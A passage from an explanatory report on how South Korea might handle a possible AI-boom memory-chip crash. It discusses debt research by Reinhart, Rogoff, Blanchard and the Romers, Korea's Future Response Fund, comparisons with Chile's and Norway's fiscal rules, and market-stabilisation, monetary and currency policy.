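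Losing access to lenders only partly explains why high-debt governments tighten their budgets. When the Romers added interest rates, credit ratings and international bailouts to their analysis, the debt ratio still predicted governments' behaviour almost as well as before. They also read contemporary country reports on 22 severe crises and found that politicians' beliefs mattered more than access to lenders in about half the cases of austerity. After 2008, for example, markets forced Spain and Italy to tighten, but Britain and Austria largely chose to.

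This matters for Korea because its government has told voters that debt below 50% of GDP is safe. If a crash took the ratio to 55%, lenders might not mind, but the government could still feel obliged to cut spending when the economy was weakest. Korea did something similar after the 1997 crisis, when it tightened its budget during an IMF rescue despite having very little public debt.

Room to cut interest rates also matters. In *Why Some Times Are Different*, an earlier paper on 24 advanced economies, the Romers found that output fell by less than 1% in countries that had both low debt and room to cut rates, and by almost 10% in countries that had neither. The Bank of Korea's rate of 3.25% gives it room to cut.

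But these studies cover financial crises, in which banks become less able to lend. A collapse in memory prices needn't cause one, because Korea's chip makers have more cash than they need. In an ordinary slump, low debt would probably help less, since the government wouldn't have to rescue any banks. Low-debt countries may also have better governments, which would help them through a crisis whatever their debt. The Romers use the debt ratio from before each crisis, but that can't completely remove this problem.

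### "Growth in a Time of Debt"

Rogoff's most famous work on public debt is also his most criticised. In "Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010), he and Carmen Reinhart grouped annual data from 20 advanced countries between 1946 and 2009 by the ratio of public debt to GDP. Growth averaged about 3-4% a year in the groups with debt below 90% of GDP and −0.1% in the group above it. Politicians in Europe and the United States quoted the 90% figure to justify spending cuts.

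Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class and couldn't. He obtained the original spreadsheet from the two economists, and in 2013 he and his professors Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published what was wrong with it. A formula had missed five rows, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. That error made headlines, but it lowered the calculated growth in the high-debt group by only 0.3 percentage points.

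Two other decisions by Reinhart and Rogoff distorted the average more. They left out some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they gave each country equal weight regardless of how many years it spent in the high-debt group. New Zealand had five such years, in which its growth averaged 2.6%. The spreadsheet used only 1951, when output fell by 7.6%, and that year counted as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt. The average covered only seven countries, so correcting New Zealand's figure alone raises it by about 1.5 percentage points. With all the corrections, Herndon, Ash and Pollin found that growth averaged 2.2% when debt was above 90% of GDP.

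Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error. They denied choosing their data to get a result, saying they had still been assembling and checking the missing years. They defended weighting countries equally, arguing that otherwise a country with decades of high debt, such as Greece, would dominate the average. They also noted that their paper had reported medians, which were far less dramatic, and that in the corrected figures growth was still a percentage point lower when debt was above 90% of GDP than when it was just below. In 2012, with Vincent Reinhart, they had examined 26 long periods of high debt since 1800 and found that growth was 1.2 percentage points lower than at other times.

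The critics were right that growth doesn't stop when debt reaches 90% of GDP, the figure that made the paper famous, but they didn't show that high debt is harmless. The harder problem is that slow growth also causes high debt, by holding down tax revenue and GDP. The economist Arindrajit Dube found that a country's debt ratio was more closely related to its past growth than to its later growth. IMF researchers reported in 2014 that there was no such threshold, and that countries with high but falling debt grew about as fast as others.

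Rogoff now writes that the early papers claimed only a correlation. That is fair to the papers, although his 2011 Bloomberg column with Reinhart was headlined "Too Much Debt Means the Economy Can't Grow". According to Eastmoney's *前IMF首席警告称：美国债务危机靠AI解决不了！* (2026), he used to worry that debt would slow American growth and has only recently begun to worry about a debt crisis. The Romers' findings support this newer concern, that debt leaves a country less able to absorb a shock, better than the 2010 paper does.

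### Blanchard's case for cheap debt

Olivier Blanchard, another former chief economist of the IMF, made the best-known argument for worrying less about debt in a 2019 lecture to the American Economic Association. Since 1950, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds had averaged 5.6%, while GDP had grown by 6.3% a year, both including inflation. If those rates held and the government borrowed 1% of GDP, never raised taxes to repay it and borrowed again to pay the interest, the debt would grow many times over in dollars but shrink to about 0.7% of GDP after 50 years. Blanchard added that government borrowing may also do less harm to private investment than economists had assumed. He said he wasn't arguing for more debt, only for a better discussion of its costs.

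Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* challenged Rogoff directly on the same point, asking who loses if a government borrows at an interest rate below the growth rate and buys something useful. Rogoff's 2015 column contains an answer. Investors may accept low interest because they fear a rare disaster and want a safe asset. A government that borrows heavily on those terms is betting that the disaster won't hit its own budget.

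His 2024 paper adds historical evidence that interest rates have been below growth rates in advanced economies for much of the past two centuries, including just before debt crises in many countries. The United States cut its debt from 106% of GDP in 1946 to 23% in 1974, partly through unexpected inflation and controls that held interest rates down, both at savers' expense. Textbooks usually credit growth, but Julien Acalin and Laurence Ball calculated that the ratio would have been 74% in 1974 without the inflation and controls.

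Blanchard and Rogoff agree on the debt equation and disagree mostly about the future of *r* − *g*. When long-term real rates rose in 2023, Blanchard wrote that governments would have to reduce their primary deficits if the markets were right.

### The advice to Korea

Korea's plan projects growth about one percentage point above the interest rate, which would meet Blanchard's condition. But much of Korea's recent growth in GDP at current prices came from higher memory-chip prices, which could fall again. If they fell far enough, growth would drop below the interest rate in the year Korea most needed to borrow.

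The advice not to build permanent spending on boom revenue holds however these disputes are resolved, because it doesn't depend on the debt supercycle or the 90% line. Suppose Korea loses tax revenue worth 3% of GDP, keeps the spending, and so runs a primary deficit of 3% of GDP every year. Even if growth is one percentage point above the interest rate, debt rises from 49% of GDP to about 73% in ten years and keeps climbing towards 300%.

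The case for preserving fiscal space is good but more modest. It is strongest if an AI crash turns into a banking crisis. At Korea's current debt ratio, the Romers' estimates suggest moderate losses from such a crisis. Rogoff also regards state pensions as a kind of junior debt, which a government can cut more easily than its bonds, though doing so is politically damaging. On that view, Korea has less fiscal space than its debt ratio of 48% suggests, because so many Koreans will soon retire.

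Research gives Korea little reason to fear that debt of about 50% of GDP will slow its growth, and none of it rules out borrowing for projects that pay for themselves. Rogoff wrote in 2015 that good infrastructure, though not mediocre projects, was worth building while interest rates were low. He also accepts borrowing in a crisis to support banks and households, as long as the government treats it as temporary.

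## How can Korea prepare?

By early December 2026, South Korea had created a large savings fund, begun collecting money for a smaller fund that buys shares, and raised interest rates. It had not passed a law limiting how fast spending can grow in good years, although such a law would follow most directly from Rogoff's advice.

### Repay debt or save the money?

A government with 100 won of windfall revenue can repay debt or put the money in a fund, and either way its finances improve by 100 won. Repaying debt saves interest and leaves politicians less to spend. If the government puts the money in a fund, it can use it in a slump without having to find new lenders.

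Korea has mostly chosen the fund. Im Yong-woo (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, reports that the Future Response Fund will start with 201.5 trillion won, well above the 162.3 trillion the government proposed. Projects get 39 trillion and the reserve 129.2 trillion. The increase comes from 2026 tax revenue that exceeded the official forecast, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). If a crash reduced tax revenue by the amount estimated earlier, the reserve would cover the loss for 14 to 19 months instead of about a year.

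Many Korean economists object that the government is saving borrowed money. In *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제*, Yeo Dong-jun (2026) quotes them calling the fund a reservoir built with debt. On 26 November, 52 members of ten academic societies called for a complete rethink. The Segye Ilbo newspaper described this as the profession's first joint statement on public finances since 2003. In August, officials at the finance ministry, which doesn't run the fund, had complained on an internal message board that the government should repay its bonds first, according to Kim Ik-hwan of the Korea Economic Daily.

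The cost of borrowing to save is fairly small. The National Assembly Budget Office called it inefficient to deposit the reserve with financial institutions while selling bonds, as Yeo (2026) reported in *미래기금 103조 쌓고 국채로 100조 빌린다…예정처 "재정운용 비효율"*. If bonds cost half a percentage point more than the deposits earn, Korea would pay about 0.65 trillion won a year on the 129.2 trillion won reserve to insure against losing 80 trillion won or more.

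A bigger danger is that the government will spend the reserve before the crash. Parliament has already taken 4.1 trillion won from it to pay for additions to the 2027 budget, some of which, such as childcare subsidies, will cost money every year. The opposition's floor leader asked whether the government was keeping the reserve to hand out before the 2028 parliamentary election (Kim Min-ji, 2026, *미래대응기금 104조, 2028 총선용 여유자금이냐*). Earlier that day, President Lee had argued in his budget speech that the reserve would let Korea avoid spending cuts and extra bond sales in a downturn.

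Saving the money in a reserve and using it to repay debt would work about equally well if the government could be trusted not to spend the reserve. Few governments can be, so Korea should probably repay more than the 17.5 trillion won by which it has cut bond sales. Repayment also lowers the debt ratio, which doesn't account for the reserve, and politicians tend to tighten budgets in a crisis when that ratio looks high.

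### Chile's copper rule

Chile is the world's largest copper producer, and its government collects taxes from private mines and profits from the state mining company, Codelco. Since 2001, the government has based its spending on the revenue it would receive if copper sold at its normal price and the economy ran at its normal pace. A panel of independent experts estimates the average copper price over the next ten years.

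Suppose copper brings in 10 for every dollar of its price per pound, and other taxes bring in 70. The experts put the normal price at $3, so normal revenue is 100, and a government aiming for a balanced budget may spend that much.

| Copper price per pound | Actual revenue | Allowed spending | Saved or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 120 | 100 | saves 20 |
| $3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $2 | 90 | 100 | withdraws 10 |

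The rule worked very well at first. The finance minister, Andrés Velasco, kept saving during the copper boom despite protests, and by the end of 2008 Chile had about $20 billion in its stabilisation fund. It withdrew about $9 billion in 2009 to fight the recession.

Later governments loosened their targets and then missed them. In 2024 the deficit, adjusted for copper prices and the business cycle, was over 3% of GDP, against a target of about 2%. Central government debt has risen from about 4% of GDP in 2007 to more than 40%, and Chile spent most of the fund during the pandemic. The rule shows how much a government can afford to spend, but nothing forces it to comply.

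The experts also raised their estimate of the normal copper price from $1.37 a pound for the 2008 budget to about $3 for 2012. Copper has stayed far above $1.37 since, so they were probably right. But that means much of the windfall Chile had treated as temporary was permanent, and the country could have afforded to spend more in 2008.

### Norway's oil fund

Norway puts all the state's oil and gas income into a fund that invests only abroad. Under a 2001 guideline, on average over time, the government may spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. In 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, roughly four times Norway's annual GDP.

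This system has held up better than Chile's, partly because nobody has to estimate a normal oil price and the main parties support it. But it has made Norway dependent on share prices instead, because withdrawals from the fund pay for about a quarter of government spending and the fund owns a lot of American technology shares.

Korea's reserve is only about 4% of GDP. At 3% a year it would provide less than 4 trillion won, while the fund's programmes for young people alone are due to receive 6.4 trillion in 2027. The reserve can therefore help in bad years, as Chile's did, but can't support permanent spending on that scale. Investing abroad, as Norway does, might still suit Korea if the fund bought foreign bonds rather than AI shares.

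### What is a normal chip price?

To copy Chile's rule, Korea would need to estimate a normal price for memory chips. This is easier for copper, because the metal doesn't change and geologists and mining companies have a reasonable idea of what it costs to mine more. Memory chips keep changing. The price of storing a given amount of data has fallen for decades, with sharp swings along the way, and HBM was a minor product until the AI boom. Nobody knows yet whether AI has permanently raised the normal price.

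Experts who disagree about the normal price will also disagree, by a much wider margin, about normal tax revenue. If one expert puts the normal price 30% below the third-quarter level and another puts it 60% below, their estimates of SK hynix's normal operating profit will be 38% and 75% below that quarter's. Samsung and SK hynix might owe about 175 trillion won in tax on their 2026 profits. If the same percentages apply to both companies, the first expert would count about 109 trillion won of that as normal and the second about 43 trillion. The second estimate is plausible, since DRAM prices fell by 60% or more in each of the last two slumps.

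Korea avoids the problem by basing its benchmark on past tax revenue instead of chip prices. According to *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (Jun, 2026), the benchmark uses the average annual growth of national tax revenue over the past decade. The government puts revenue expected above the benchmark into the fund and can withdraw money when revenue falls below the benchmark.

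However, the boom can raise a ten-year average. If revenue grew 5% a year for eight years and then 28% and 22%, roughly its growth in 2026 and in the 2027 budget, average growth over the ten years would be about 9%. If the ten-year period moves forward each year, the benchmark will soon rise almost twice as fast as before, and the government will treat more chip revenue as normal. After a crash, the government could also withdraw more, because revenue would be further below the benchmark. Leaving 2026 and 2027 out of the average would fix this.

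The National Assembly Budget Office expects revenue to exceed the benchmark in 2027 and 2028 but not in 2029 or 2030. The fund may therefore receive money for only two years, but its projects will still need funding after that.

### A limit on spending

The benchmark determines what goes into the fund, but it doesn't limit total spending. The opposition People Power Party wants a fiscal rule written into law. Its leader raised this in October with the new finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, who took no position, Kim Min-ji reported.

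A fiscal rule that limits the deficit is loosest in a boom, and in a slump it forces cuts unless the law allows an exception. In 2022 the previous government proposed limiting the managed deficit to 3% of GDP, but parliament never passed the proposal. In 2027 that limit would be about 94 trillion won, while the planned deficit is 7.8 trillion, so the government could spend 86 trillion more and still comply. If a crash cut revenue by 80-110 trillion, Korea would be near or over the limit even without that extra spending.

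A limit on spending growth would address Rogoff's concern more directly. If total spending could grow by only 4% in 2028, in line with the GDP growth the government expects, it would be about 40 trillion won lower than planned. But the government would have to turn down some good projects, or cut other spending to pay for them.

### Borrowing to buy shares

In the earlier margin loan example, an investor puts up 4 million won, borrows 6 million and faces a forced sale once the shares have lost more than 16%. If the investor had to put up 6 million and could borrow only 4 million, the shares could fall 44% before a forced sale. The KOSPI fell only slightly more than that from June to its November low. A stricter limit would keep some people with little money out of the market, and others would use ordinary bank loans instead.

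Regulators should ideally tighten such limits while prices are rising and relax them after a crash, but Korea tightened too late. Brokers agreed on a plan to control their margin lending on 23 September, three months after the peak, and promised on 30 November to carry it out faithfully, according to Yoon Hee-sung (2026), in *금융당국, 증안펀드 증액 결정⋯10.7조 출자기관 자금 납입 시작*.

From 9 November until 31 January, the government also suspended the rule that shares must be worth at least 140% of the loan (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026, *Taiwan, China tap market rescue funds. Why won't Korea?*). This gives investors time, but a broker that waits while prices keep falling may recover less than it lent. The suspension also ends at an awkward time, because hyperscalers start announcing their annual results and budgets in late January.

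### The stock market stabilisation fund

The stabilisation fund collects money from banks, insurers, brokers and other financial institutions, and buys shares when panic drives prices down. The institutions have so far pledged only 10.76 trillion won, though newspapers often call it a 20 trillion won fund. Jun (2026) reported in *Financial firms seek softer rules as stock stabilization fund may grow* that they made the pledge in 2020 and paid in the first tenth, 1.076 trillion, on 2 December 2026. Park Moon-soo and Choi Doo-sun (2026) reported in *5대 금융, 2조씩 더 내도… 시장에선 "20조 규모로 역부족"* that the five largest financial groups have considered pledging up to 2 trillion won each to bring the total to 20 trillion.

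Korea bought shares through such funds in 1990, 2003 and 2008. The 1990 fund failed to stop the decline. Shares recovered after the purchases of 2003 and 2008, but the economic trouble was also easing by then. In 2020, prices rebounded before the fund bought anything. The current fund had not announced any purchases by early December, though the KOSPI jumped 6.21% on 30 November as the institutions began paying in, according to Lee Yeon-woo (2026), in *Korea's $8.1 bil. market stabilization fund may fall short of stemming rout*.

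Even 20 trillion won would be only 0.46% of the value of the Korean stock market. Foreigners sold a net 5 trillion won of shares on 28 July alone, so the whole fund could absorb about four days like that. Yoon points out that if the fund buys the main index, as in the past, about half the money will go into Samsung and SK hynix, the two shares foreigners have sold most. The fund could end up helping them leave at a better price. It must also sell its shares eventually, which could push prices down again, as Noh Young-hyun (2026) warned in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스에만 3조4000억원?*

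The fund also strains banks. A bank that pledges 2 trillion won and pays in 200 billion still owes 1.8 trillion. Under the liquidity rules, it must count 40% of that, 720 billion, as cash it may have to pay out within 30 days, and hold enough liquid assets to cover that amount. Banks have asked regulators to relax the rules, but this would leave them with fewer liquid assets to draw on just as an AI downturn might cause losses on their loans.

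Another objection is that a rescue fund encourages risk, because people who expect help after a crash will borrow more in the next boom. This objection is weak so far, since the KOSPI lost almost half its value before the institutions paid anything. But in early November the analyst Anna Wu suggested that a fall below 5,000 could prompt the authorities to act. The index closed below 5,000 on 17 November, and five days later the government signalled that it might use the fund. Investors could reasonably conclude that the government will defend that level.

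Lee Hyo-seop of the Korea Capital Market Institute recommends using the fund only when forced selling spreads and buyers disappear, and then in stages. That seems right. Korean shares fell because investors lost confidence in AI. A Korean fund can't restore that confidence, though it can keep trading orderly for a few days. President Lee said on 29 November that he doubted the fund would have much real effect.

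### Interest rates

The Bank of Korea can't deflate an American bubble, since hyperscalers don't borrow at Korean rates. But raising its rate to 3.25% can discourage Koreans from borrowing to buy shares and apartments, and give the bank more room to cut rates in a slump. Households with variable-rate loans pay more interest as a result, but their incomes have hardly benefited from the chip boom.

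Heavy government spending also makes monetary policy harder. A 13.3% budget increase adds to demand while the central bank is trying to lower inflation, so interest rates may have to stay higher than they otherwise would. KDI has advised keeping policy tight and being careful about permanent spending.

Central bank independence would matter more after a crash. The government owes over 1,500 trillion won, so a one-percentage-point cut in interest rates would eventually save it about 15 trillion won a year. After losing 80 trillion won in tax revenue, any finance minister would be tempted to push for a cut. But if investors thought the government was choosing the rate, they would expect more inflation and demand higher yields on long-term bonds, which could wipe out the saving. The panellists in Seoul defended the bank's independence, as Bae noted, and preserving it requires no spending.

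### Dollars for a crisis

In a financial panic, Korean banks and companies need dollars to repay foreign loans. The Bank of Korea can lend them dollars from its foreign exchange reserves, which were about $430 billion in late 2025. It can also use a swap line, an agreement with another central bank to trade currencies and trade them back later at the same rate. The US Federal Reserve gave Korea a $30 billion line in October 2008 and a $60 billion line in March 2020. The 2020 line expired at the end of 2021.

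A swap line costs almost nothing until the borrower uses it, but the Federal Reserve decides who gets one. Korea controls its own reserves, but holding them ties up money in safe assets with modest returns. Buying more dollars during the chip boom would slow the won's rise and help other exporters, but it would also annoy the US Treasury, which watches Korea for signs that it is holding its currency down.

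Korea needs a dollar swap line less than it did in 2008, because it now earns far more abroad than it spends there. But an AI crash would reduce its dollar earnings just as frightened investors wanted dollars. It would make sense to negotiate a swap line while the country has a record surplus and isn't desperate.

### Wider use of the won

Rogoff called the Bank of Korea's efforts to internationalise the won very wise, Kim Byeo-ri reported. The protection he mentioned would help companies that borrow abroad. A debt of $100 million is worth 130 billion won at 1,300 won to the dollar, but 150 billion if the won falls to 1,500. If foreigners had been willing to lend in won, the company would still owe 130 billion. Companies that trade in won also save the cost of changing money and insuring against exchange rate changes.

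Foreigners will lend in won only if they can easily sell the currency, including when Seoul's banks are closed. Korea restricted offshore trading of the won after its 1997 crisis and has been gradually loosening the rules. It extended onshore trading to 2 a.m. in 2024 and planned to move to 24-hour trading in 2026.

The same freedom makes it easier for money to leave Korea. Foreigners who hold more won assets can sell more of them in a panic, and speculators who can borrow won abroad can bet against it. This adds less risk than it might seem, because traders outside Korea already bet on the won through contracts settled in dollars. Foreigners sold a net 224 trillion won of KOSPI shares between January and late November, yet the won closed at 1,326 to the dollar on 1 December, according to Lee Hyo-jin (2026), in *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*.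 But exporters were bringing home record dollar earnings at the time, and in an AI crash those earnings could shrink while foreigners sold just as heavily.

Rogoff's praise for wider use of the won is reasonable for the long run, but it would do little for Korea if a crash came in 2027 or 2028. Less than 3% of Korean exports are priced in won, and chip buyers are used to paying in dollars. Korea should open the market gradually and keep its limits on banks' short-term dollar borrowing, because such borrowing caused much of the damage in 1997 and 2008.

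### Industries other than memory

The new fund will spend 13.7 trillion won on growth industries in 2027. Its seven priority sectors include energy, biotechnology, quantum technology and aerospace, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026). The main budget has another 21.3 trillion won for semiconductors, AI data centres and "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that run on AI, as Jun (2026) reported in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*.

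Much of this adds to Korea's bet on AI. A robot maker may have different customers from SK hynix, but an AI data centre in Korea would lose value in the same crash as one in Texas. Even makers of electrical transformers now sell to American data centres. Officials who want to diversify should ask who will buy an industry's products if hyperscalers stop building. Ships, medicines and defence equipment pass that test fairly well.

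Officials are not especially good at predicting which companies or industries will succeed, and some subsidies pay companies for what they would have done anyway. Training, basic research and better power lines are safer investments, because many industries can use them even if the government guesses wrong. None of these would replace lost chip income within two years, since new industries take a decade or more to grow.

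### The case for spending now

Supporters of the budget can argue that waiting also costs money. If a project returns 8% a year and the fund's deposits earn 3%, the country forgoes 5 won a year for every 100 won left in the fund. Korea's workforce is also shrinking, so a project that makes workers more productive is worth more now, while there are more workers to benefit.

Expanding the electricity supply is probably the best example of an investment that would be useful whether or not the AI boom lasts. The chip plants planned in Yongin will need roughly 15 gigawatts, about as much as eleven of Korea's newest nuclear reactors produce. Power lines take years to build, and a finished plant earns nothing without electricity. If chip demand collapsed, other factories and electric cars could still use much of the extra power.

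Korea also has good reason to help young people, who Rogoff said need hope. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less than others and took around ten years to catch up. Young Koreans could lose a great deal if they can't find a first job.

But not everything in the fund fits this argument. The opposition claims that 17 trillion won of the proposed project money was for cash handouts and that 18.3 trillion was for existing programmes under new names. The government, however, says it has ended about 2,100 programmes and redirected or saved 107.2 trillion won across the budget.

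Open-ended spending commitments conflict most with saving. A 10 trillion won power line is a one-time expense, apart from maintenance, while a benefit of 10 trillion won a year costs 50 trillion over five years. If parliament wants such a benefit, it should fund it with a tax that doesn't depend on memory chip prices.

Saving and spending the windfall are easier to combine if the government plans the timing. It could build the most urgent power lines now and prepare others for a slump, when chip makers would postpone plants and builders would need the work. Building everything during the boom would mean competing with Samsung and SK hynix for the same workers and paying more. The government could also run modest programmes for young people now and save part of the windfall for hiring and training subsidies when jobs become scarce and young people need the help most.
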